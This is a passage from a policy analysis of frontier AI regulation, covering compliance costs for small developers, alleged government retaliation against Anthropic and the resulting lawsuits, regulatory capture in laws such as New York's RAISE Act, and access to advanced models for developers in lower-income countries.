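None of Fuller's eight requirements concerns cost, so a law could meet them all and still ruin small developers. The likelihood of this depends on the cost of compliance, and the published estimates of that cost are poor.

The Commerce Department expected a proposed rule on quarterly reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, one of the few such estimates for frontier developers. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) calculated that this was 333 hours per company. Industry groups told the department that its figure was much too low. Rinehart also prompted three chatbots to act as compliance officers, which produced first-year estimates of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. This is weak evidence, but even the highest figure would be cheap for a frontier developer. At about $100 an hour, roughly what California's economists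 assumed for lawyers, 1,140 hours would cost $114,000, or about 0.1% of a $100 million training run.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites an estimate that the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or as much as 17% of development costs. If both figures describe the same project, it cost about €2.4 million to develop, far less than a frontier model. The same €400,000 would add only 0.4% to the cost of a €100 million model.

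The two calculations show why a fixed cost weighs more on a small firm. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites a more dramatic example from Harvard Kennedy School researchers, in which fixed compliance costs triple and a start-up's operating margin falls from 13% to minus 7%. If tripling the costs lowers the margin by 20 percentage points, they must have started at 10% of revenue, which is a large share. The example appears to come from a simulation in the Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization Maybe Holding Start-Ups Back*, which drew on its authors' experience with one autonomous-driving start-up. It illustrates how fixed costs can affect a small firm but can't establish how large they usually are.

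Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides better evidence because economists have studied real companies under it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews this research and finds the average effects fairly modest. One study found that technology companies' profits fell by 2.1%. Another found that companies stored 26% less data, but their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. According to the review, there is more robust evidence that the cost fell on small firms, while large ones benefited as the market became more concentrated.

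Paperwork is unlikely to create serious unfairness among the few companies that can afford frontier training. It matters more if lawmakers set a threshold low enough to cover start-ups, or extend duties to companies that adapt other people's models. Among safeguards, monitoring costs grow roughly with use, so a small developer with few customers pays less. But protecting weights against a foreign intelligence service costs much the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so this requirement could be very hard on a newcomer.

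Some laws impose lighter duties on smaller companies. California exempts developers with lower revenue from some duties, and the AI Act provides for simplified compliance by small and medium-sized companies, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes. India's data protection law reserves its heaviest duties for the largest data processors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* supports this structure but warns that the government, which designates those companies, could use that power for other purposes. An exemption based on published revenue figures gives the government less room to do this.

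Lighter duties for small developers are less fair to everyone else. A cyberattack harms its victims just as much if the model behind it came from a start-up. If a small company's model is dangerous enough to need testing, a regulator could pay for the tests instead of waiving them, which would protect the company's budget without exposing the public to more risk.

### Favours and retaliation

An official with discretion could see at once which of the two models trained with equal compute needed more attention. The same official could also hold back a model because its developer had criticised the government, and outsiders might be unable to distinguish that decision from one based on risk.

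In a hypothetical example from the Center for American Progress, officials could use the secret framework of August 2026 to name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" and give it early access to a new model before an election, while leaving out the Democratic National Committee. In a second example, a president holds back one company's model and allows the release of a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but the examples show that secrecy would make it hard for even an honest government to prove that it had chosen its partners properly.

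The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, argues that the Pentagon has already retaliated against Anthropic for publicly refusing its demands about military use. The group says the June export controls may have been another punishment or just a misguided security measure. Its main complaint about the controls is unequal treatment, since other models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing.

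That complaint depends on which models count as similar. Anthropic's tests of weaker models are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration was not special, but they don't show that those models were as capable overall. Officials have never published the standard that Mythos supposedly set, so neither side can settle the argument.

EFF also objects on grounds of free speech. In the 1990s it fought export controls on encryption software and helped to establish that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects code as speech. The comparison seems stronger for open-weight models than for Fable, because the encryption cases were about people who wanted to publish code. Fable's users see only the model's answers, not its code or weights.

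Londoño (2026), writing from a libertarian position, argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and that this puts protected expression at risk. The harm could spread well beyond the punished company, because a developer that expects to need approval for its next model has a reason to keep quiet about military contracts or immigration policy, even if no official ever mentions these topics.

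The government denies that it was retaliating. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, former White House AI czar David Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The later request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 also supports this denial. But Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export control as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Hegseth did not impose the control, and his reaction doesn't prove a motive, but it makes it harder to accept on trust that the two disputes were unrelated.

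### What a developer can contest

American courts normally review agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", so in practice the agency must consider the relevant evidence, explain its decision, and give a good reason for treating similar cases differently. This standard would suit a developer in Anthropic's position very well.

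Congress, however, exempted export controls from most of that law. The exemption, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, covers the sections on public notice and comment and on judicial review, with narrow exceptions. Commerce can therefore impose a licence requirement through an "is informed" letter, which the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential written notice to a specific company.

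A developer can still argue that the department acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers, but it will probably lose. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), Commerce had put a spinning mill in Xinjiang on a list of companies barred from receiving American exports, citing forced labour, which the company denied. The D.C. Circuit required the company to show that the department had plainly violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute, not just made an ordinary mistake of law or fact. Quoting an earlier case, the court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", and the company failed to get an injunction.

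This standard would have weakened two good arguments against the June letter. The first was that Lutnick had stretched a regulation about particular countries to cover all foreigners. That is mainly a complaint that the department broke its own regulation, and the judges in *Changji Esquel* doubted whether such a breach could meet the standard. The second was that letting someone use a model is not an export, because the user receives answers, not the underlying technology. The Harvard Law Review essay makes a strong case for this reading, but a court would ask whether Congress had clearly forbidden the opposite reading.

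No court decided either point. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that had sued, dropped its case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The firm complained that an agency could cut off a commercial service "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion was in some ways worse off than Anthropic, because officials at least telephoned Anthropic, while its customers lost a product they depended on and had no part in the talks about restoring it.

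Constitutional claims are harder for Congress to bar from court. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring them even though Congress had left dismissals to the director's discretion. A developer could claim that the government denied it due process or punished its speech. To prove retaliation, it would have to show that its speech partly motivated the decision, and the government could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without that speech. A developer that never learns the official reasons will struggle to show that its speech was a motive.

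Commerce could make its decisions fairer without waiting for Congress to restore full review. Moloney (2025) proposed that the committee that manages the export blacklist give companies fact-based reasons, cite the part of the statute it relies on, and adopt a more accurate timetable for removal. These changes would also help AI developers. Mayer Brown suggested that officials could publish a control in an existing holding category for new technologies once they had identified the technical features that worried them. Every developer would then face the same control, and none would have to infer it from a letter sent to a rival.

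### Anthropic's lawsuits

Anthropic's litigation concerns the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, which restricts government business, not public release. But the litigation is the best evidence so far of how American judges respond when an AI company alleges retaliation and the government invokes national security.

Hegseth had demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March 2026 he issued the label under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. According to Lawfare, it alleged unlawful procedure, retaliation for protected views and denial of due process. A judge in San Francisco blocked one designation in March while the case continued, but in April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to pause the other. According to MeriTalk, the appeals court said Anthropic had not shown that its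 speech "has been chilled" during the case.

On 27 August the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, struck down the first designation as unconstitutional retaliation. The most telling evidence in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) is that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after labelling it a danger, which Lin found inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The main dispute was over a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk with words such as "sabotage" and "manipulate". The majority decided that manipulation does not require a bad motive, so the Pentagon could exclude a company for controlling how its product works, even if it did so honestly. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deception and subversion. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision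 Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, warns that the majority's reading could turn a law meant to protect against foreign spies into a way to coerce suppliers.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint that it had received no advance notice. The judges said that urgency allowed the Pentagon to hear the company afterwards, and that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic had since responded to the Pentagon's evidence and lost. This answer is weak in one respect, because an official who has announced a decision has a reputation to defend, which usually makes a hearing afterwards worth less than one beforehand.

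The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that the company was excluded for refusing a contract term, not for that advocacy. Lin had reached a different conclusion about the same dispute, but the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower law she was applying, so the rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested.

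On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the second designation remains in force.

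Even if the ruling survives, it may have limited relevance to release decisions. A government normally has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to stop a company from selling to the public. But the judges' deference on national security could carry over more easily, because officials would give the same reason for holding back a model.

### Two models with the same score

In a hypothetical case, companies A and B each build a model that scores 70% on a hacking test, where 60% is the threshold for extra scrutiny. A's model goes on general release, but officials hold back B's model a month after B criticised the government.

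The two models may differ in their safeguards. Suppose testers try 200 harmful prompts on each, and A's filters miss two while B's miss six. If a published rule requires filters to stop at least 98% of such prompts, A passes with 99% and B fails with 97%. The regulator has to show only that B failed a test that A passed, regardless of B's politics.

Under a standard such as "unreasonable risk", the regulator would have to show that the difference between A's and B's filters was real and mattered. B's filters missed three times as many prompts, but if the two sets of filters were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. A careful reviewer would ask for more tests. If A's filters then missed 20 of 2,000 prompts and B's missed 60, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A rule-based threshold is easier to apply evenly, but it can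 penalise B for bad luck.

| System | What could justify holding back only B | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| One published capability threshold | Nothing, since both models have the same score | Anyone who can see the scores |
| The same threshold plus a published test of safeguards | B failed the second test | Anyone who can see both results |
| A published standard, with reasons and an appeal | Evidence of a real difference in risk, which B has a chance to answer | A court or tribunal |
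| A secret threshold | A difference on a test fixed before officials saw either model | Inspectors or judges with access to the test |
| An export-control letter | An official finding of risk, with little obligation to compare B with A | A court, but only for a clear breach of the statute or the Constitution |
| Each company's own policy | B's policy is stricter, or its staff are less confident | Mostly B's own board |

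B's behavior could also be a fair reason to hold back only its model, for example if officials warned both companies about a jailbreak and A fixed it in a day while B ignored the message for a week. To justify that decision, officials would need a dated warning, with enough technical detail for B to act on, and a record of B's response. They would also have to show that they would treat A the same way if it ignored a warning. A written warning would have prevented much of the argument about the June phone calls.

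## Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry, or part of it, and away from the public's. It can happen even when officials give every company a fair hearing. Opponents of AI licensing warn of capture because they fear that large developers would use overly strict licensing rules to shut out rivals. Opponents of voluntary safety policies also warn of capture, but they fear that the same developers are writing their own rules and making them too weak.

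### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Most discussions of regulatory capture begin with this article, although it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

Stigler predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control who could enter its market. It would usually prefer this to a cash subsidy, which it would have to share with every newcomer. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Railways had similarly used regulation against trucks when they were a new technology. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one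 railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. For frontier AI, the closest equivalent would be a licence that only existing developers could realistically obtain.

Stigler later recommended inferring a law's true purpose from who gained by it. Anyone using that method will find capture almost everywhere, because nearly every regulation benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for much more evidence. Someone alleging capture must first give a falsifiable account of what the public interest required. They must then show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, that the industry deliberately pushed for the shift, and that this pressure plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

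In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and that it would grow more sympathetic to the railways as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have often quoted as proof of capture, records only what one interested observer expected to happen.

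They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than if the regulation did not exist or officials replaced it completely. Weak capture reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves some, and they expect it to be fairly common. The distinction matters for AI because people who detect some industry influence often conclude that the government should not regulate at all.

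Policymakers can ask companies for help without being captured by them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek out experts, who in AI mostly work for dominant companies with an interest in the answer. For example, an official might ask a developer whether filters could stop 99% of attacks. If the developer honestly answers that 95% is the best anyone can do, a rule set at 95% reflects its expertise. But if its engineers have already reached 99% and it says 95% to save money, it has weakened the rule for its own benefit. The official hears the same answer in both cases and can tell them apart only by asking someone else, such as a government laboratory or a rival developer.

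### How company policies became law

AI companies invented much of what lawmakers later required. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large developers, dates frontier safety frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs and METR published a primer. More than a dozen companies followed after signing the Seoul Commitments, voluntary promises made at a 2024 summit. California's SB 53 then required large developers to publish and follow a framework, and New York adopted almost the same requirement. The EU's code of practice asks signatories for a similar document. Under all three, each company writes the thresholds for its own models.

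Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that companies have largely defined release thresholds and also judge whether their own models cross them. They want governments, academics and civil society groups to help set the thresholds. They also doubt that cross-industry initiatives are independent, since these initiatives get nearly all their funding from leading developers.

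A rule's origin in company practice does not by itself show capture. Lawmakers often start from existing good practice, and SB 53 turned a promise that a company could ignore into a legal duty. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a former congressional staffer gives the less generous explanation that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they then avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. Both explanations can be true of the same law. A useful way to separate them is to look at what happened to lawmakers' proposals that went beyond existing practice.

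The legislature's version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act prohibited large developers from any release that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a proposal that matched SB 53 nearly word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). AI companies and start-ups had been urging similar changes, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed the ban on releases posing an unreasonable risk, according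 to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They also removed the annual independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

The sponsors won some things back. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office can write further rules. Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the sponsors, described the negotiations as a fight against "tech and venture capital trying to literally write their own AI safety laws".

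The main provisions came from different places and benefit different developers.

| Provision | Who proposed it | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | The US government used it in 2023, and state lawmakers adopted it | Developers of models below the line |
| Full duties only above $500 million in revenue | California's lawmakers, then Hochul in New York | Start-ups with rich investors and few sales, and some foreign developers |
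| A safety framework that the developer writes | Companies began the practice, and California made it law | Companies that already had a framework |
| Removal of the RAISE Act's release ban | Hochul, after companies asked for a law closer to SB 53 | Every large developer |

The removal of the ban meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test. Companies asked for a law like California's, Governor Hochul proposed one, and the ban disappeared. It is harder to show that the public interest required the ban. The elected legislature's vote for it is one reasonable measure of the public interest, but the same legislature later accepted its removal, and courts might have taken decades to give "unreasonable risk" a clear meaning. Hochul may also have wanted two large states to have matching laws, regardless of what the companies wanted. Industry pressure probably contributed to the removal, but nobody has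 shown how much. If this was capture, it was weak capture, because New York will still get more information than it would with no law.

The case for regulatory capture is somewhat stronger for the audits, because an independent group had judged them to be in the public interest. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's AI policy working group had recommended third-party audits. Neither California's nor New York's final law requires them.

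The revenue threshold fits the usual account of capture by large companies much less well. The sponsors wanted a threshold based on spending on computation, which would have covered developers with large training budgets but little revenue. The revenue test exempts those developers from the full duties but covers OpenAI and Anthropic. Stigler found that oil import quotas also favoured small firms. In 1959 the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. Small firms can have more influence in politics than in the market, so a law that favours them may still reflect lobbying.

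In Europe, one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to raise the AI Act's compute thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. The act's threshold is still only a tenth of the American one, so any success was limited. Companies may have had more influence over the code of practice. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that successive drafts weakened the code until its human rights protections became optional. Changing which harms companies must consider could affect release decisions as much as a higher compute threshold would.

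### Influence over single decisions

When officials decide case by case, each decision gives a company a new chance to influence them. At a Senate hearing in 1975, Donald Baker, a Justice Department lawyer, blamed the Civil Aeronautics Board's failures on "the discretion the agency has and the use of it". He added that regulators with broad discretion had generally used it to favour the industries they regulated. Carpenter and Moss say the board's control over new airlines is probably the American case that comes closest to meeting their test for regulatory capture, but they question the evidence even in that case.

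The closest comparison in frontier AI is the alarm over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns with the administration, according to a single source in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). The export controls followed within about a day. White House adviser David Sacks attributed the discovery to a "trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government (Fortune, 2026).

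Amazon builds frontier models and stood to gain from a rival's trouble, but it had also invested billions of dollars in that rival, Anthropic, as Tom's Hardware noted. A responsible company should report a jailbreak, and a call from a competitor can be both self-interested and correct. Showing capture would require evidence that the callers exaggerated the danger or sought a response that the danger did not justify. No such evidence has become public, and an Amazon spokesperson told Axios that the company doesn't share the details of such discussions.

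Anthropic also argued its case to the White House by telephone but failed to persuade officials (Fortune, 2026), so private access did not guarantee success. Still, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) raises a reasonable concern about cronyism, because the process relied on private talks and a private company's warning, with no published expert evaluation. These facts show an opportunity for capture, but they cannot show that capture happened, because they would look much the same if every official had acted honestly.

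Officials may also depend on companies for evidence. A developer can influence a decision without falsifying anything, by choosing which tests to run and which results to explain in detail. The former congressional staffer who spoke to Wei and colleagues likened arguing with companies about technical matters to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Rules do not remove this problem. Large developers covered by California's and New York's laws send regulators summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and even a precise capability threshold does little to limit a developer's influence if only the developer runs the test.

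Companies can also gain influence when officials move into industry, and may hire them for their contacts, their knowledge, or both. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left to become a policy executive at Microsoft, which later became the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from parts of the EU's AI Act, for which Mistral would have qualified. The experts who told Wei and colleagues about these cases disagreed about how much such moves mattered, but some expected more of them once an official's interpretation of one line of law could determine whether a company made money.

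### Whether a captured rule lasts longer

Supporters of rules usually argue that an industry can capture a rule only while officials are writing it, when the public can watch. Critics usually reply that a captured rule lasts longer than a captured discretionary decision. Both claims need some qualification.

The RAISE Act supports the claim about visibility, because anyone can compare the legislature's text with the final version. But the negotiations were private, and people outside them learned from an unnamed source that the release ban had been removed. Similarly, the public can see that the maximum period of government access in President Trump's June 2026 executive order shrank after technology executives reportedly objected, but not how much each executive contributed to the change.

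Rules are also made in several stages, so a company that loses an argument at one stage can often try again at the next. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, the governor rewrote it, and a state office may now add to it. Under SB 53, companies can revise their frameworks, so the thresholds in them can change without a new law.

A well-known example of a lasting rule is the American limit on cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they liked the barrier the limit created for newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limit might have lasted because of inertia, public support, or the many points at which American politics can block a change. This is a good reason not to infer capture from a rule's stability, but the same obstacles would protect a captured rule as well as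 a good one.

Captured discretion can also last for decades. If its critics were right, the Civil Aeronautics Board kept out new trunk airlines for at least 33 years without needing a rule against them. Officials follow habits and precedents, and companies that benefit from them have good reason to encourage this.

Whether a rule is safer than case-by-case review can depend on how long the rule stays captured. In a hypothetical example, a regulator makes ten release decisions a year. Industry has a 25% chance of capturing a rule that governs all of them, or a 10% chance of capturing each decision made separately. Over four years, case-by-case review produces an average of four captured decisions out of 40. A rule that is never repaired produces an average of ten, because capturing it affects all 40 decisions. If lawmakers repair a captured rule after one year, the average falls to 2.5. The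 rule is therefore safer only if they repair it within about 19 months. Scheduled reviews would help, but each one would also give lobbyists another chance to influence the rule.

### Interviews and lobbying data

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 on how industry was influencing American AI policy. Most interviewees came from research organisations and civil society, and the group included a current and a former congressional staffer and a few Europeans. None worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a table of possible channels of influence and asked which were most relevant.

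Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, but many worried about its influence. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run already cost a billion dollars. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10. Some saw company safety policies as a form of agenda-setting, because the policies gave lawmakers a ready-made idea of what regulation should look like.

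The 17 interviews help identify how influence might work, but they cannot establish how common each channel is. The researchers chose interviewees partly for convenience, and showing them a list may have prompted some answers. The interviews also took place before SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Fable controls. Interviewees proposed 14 different goals for AI regulation, and people who disagree about what regulation is for will also disagree about whether industry has captured it.

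The study cites figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry hired 85% of those active in 2023. In the same year, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry.

Birhane and colleagues report that a new super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections, has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The researchers also criticise the European Commission for adopting the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before the law was fully in force. The pledge shows how much some investors and executives care about AI policy, but linking their money to a particular threshold would need separate evidence.

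For the same study, the researchers coded 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and counted 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. The count includes much that Carpenter and Moss would not accept as capture, such as disputed interpretations of copyright and privacy law, where a company may have broken the law without changing it. The researchers state that they did not measure the extent of capture, so the total is better evidence of how often journalists describe corporate influence than of how often that influence succeeds.

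*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a partial counterargument. It observes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulation to keep out competitors, which agrees with what most of the interviewees feared. It also warns that many other groups could try to influence a central AI regulator, including lawyers, media companies and healthcare providers whose income AI threatens. A professional association might oppose a model's release on safety grounds when it mainly fears competition. Researchers studying capture should therefore look for pressure to withhold models as well as to release them.

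### Advantages without capture

Large companies can also do better than small ones when nobody has captured the regulator. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows this with a mathematical model of drug approval. The regulator in the model cares about its reputation for safety and finds an approval hard to reverse. Waiting gives it more evidence but annoys patients who want the drug. It therefore approves a drug only when the benefit of approval exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of learning more.

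Even if all companies have equal political influence, established ones gain in three ways. The regulator knows more about a company that has submitted many products, so it needs less time to become confident. This helps a familiar company even if its safety record is somewhat below average. The first drug for a disease tends to get a faster decision than later drugs, even better ones, because patients have no alternative and press harder for it. Large companies can also survive delays that would ruin small ones.

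A simplified AI example shows how familiarity works. Say a reviewer scores each model's risk out of 100 and will decide only when the standard error of the score is no more than two points. Each week of testing gives an independent result with a standard error of six points. Before testing starts, the reviewer's estimate has a standard error *s*, which is 2.5 points for a familiar company and ten for a newcomer. The number of weeks needed, *n*, must satisfy:

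1/*s*² + *n*/36 ≥ 1/4

The familiar company waits four weeks and the newcomer waits nine, even if their models get the same score. If each week of delay costs $10 million, the newcomer loses $50 million more because the reviewer knows less about it.

Carpenter cites some evidence for this pattern in a 1995 government study, which found that companies with more drug submissions had shorter reviews. Someone following Stigler's method might see favouritism in the same figures. Carpenter's model does not rule out favouritism, and he expects capture to increase these advantages where large companies also have political power, as AI companies do.

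Investigators could distinguish familiarity from capture by following newcomers over time. If familiarity is the cause, a newcomer's reviews should get shorter as it submits more models, whether or not it hires lobbyists, whereas under capture the delays should depend more on political connections. The government has reviewed too few frontier AI models, and published too little about those reviews, to allow this comparison. OpenAI kept experts in Washington for GPT-5.6. A company with ten employees could not easily have done the same, and might have waited longer even if the officials had no favourites.

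## Market access and developers in lower-income countries

A company can lose access to advanced AI even without regulatory capture, because some rules and partner lists exclude most countries. Market access concerns both buyers, who want to build on another company's advanced model, for example through an API, and sellers, who want to release their own models abroad. A restriction that stops one may not affect the other, though people often conflate the two.

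The World Bank sorts countries by national income per person into low-, lower-middle-, upper-middle- and high-income groups. In its July 2025 classification, Kenya and India were lower-middle-income, the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) was low-income, and Brazil, South Africa and China were upper-middle-income. "Lower-income" here means low- and lower-middle-income.

According to World Bank research from 2025, high-income countries have about 17% of the world's people but had produced nearly nine-tenths of notable AI models. They also had about three-quarters of the capacity in shared data centres, while low-income countries had almost none. About a quarter of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with roughly one in 20 in middle-income countries and fewer than one in 100 in low-income ones. These usage figures have probably changed most, because many more people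 use AI now. Computing capacity and advanced models remain concentrated mainly in the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

Most developers in lower-income countries are buyers of AI models. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) argues that African developers choose models mainly for affordability, access and agency.

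The published compute thresholds place fairly little burden on small sellers. A Kenyan company that trained a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model on another 24 billion tokens of clinical notes would use about 10²² operations for that extra training, a thousandth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. It would still have to comply with privacy and medical-device law in each country.

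### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most capable closed models, to any country, with exceptions for favoured destinations. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) groups countries into three tiers under the rule.

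| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of controlled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea | Almost unrestricted | Allowed, with security conditions |
| 2 | Most of the world, including Kenya, India and Brazil | Allowed up to a cap | Local companies normally refused, though tier 1 companies could store weights there securely |
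| 3 | China, Russia and about 20 others, including the DRC and Haiti | Normally refused | Normally refused |

Every tier 1 destination is high-income. BIS wanted governments that could stop the technology from being passed on, which takes a well-staffed export-control agency that many poorer countries lack. Income itself was not a criterion, and BIS put wealthy Singapore and Israel in tier 2. Tier 3 followed an existing list of restricted countries, which included nine of the World Bank's 25 low-income countries.

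The chip limits would have mattered much more to someone training a frontier model than to someone adapting one. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a tier 2 company could receive 26.9 million units of processing performance a year, or about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, through a simplified exception. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 1,700 chips would need more than four and a half years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but could fine-tune the clinical model in about four hours.

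The control on weights covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless someone had published the weights. BIS also excluded closed models that took less compute than a developer would need to match the best published model, so every advance in open-weight models would have exempted some closed ones. A company could ask BIS to confirm that a particular model was exempt.

These controls applied to copies of the weights. A Kenyan company could still have used a controlled model through an API, so the rule restricted buyers much less than the map of tiers suggests. The rule also applied to sellers outside the United States, because BIS claimed authority over closed models trained abroad on chips subject to American controls. A Kenyan developer of such a model would have needed an American licence to send its weights to a customer in Uganda.

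On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the new administration announced it was withdrawing the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected to the burden on American companies and to "downgrading" dozens of countries to "second-tier status", and promised a replacement.

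A year later, the department had told its staff not to enforce the rule but had not formally repealed it, according to a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The country-based exception was still in the federal regulations in August 2026 (eCFR, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*). A lawyer in Nairobi who read only the regulations would therefore have been wrong about what the government enforced.

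### Glasswing, the June ban and the G7

Anthropic chose the partners for Project Glasswing, its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, case by case. It began with roughly 50 and announced about 150 more, in more than 15 countries, on 2 June 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic and estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

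This is a sensible way to ration a scarce and dangerous tool, but it favours companies with customers around the world. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so software that held the health records of every Kenyan would still fall short of the typical partner. (Anthropic was describing most partners, not setting a minimum.)

The *Financial Times* named 14 of the countries, according to Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026). All are high-income except India. None of them is in Africa or Latin America, although at least two countries remain unnamed. Countries outside the list also benefit, because many partners maintain software that people use everywhere. A clinic in Nairobi is safer if a partner fixes a flaw in its operating system, but nobody in the programme would look for flaws in software that only Kenyan clinics use.

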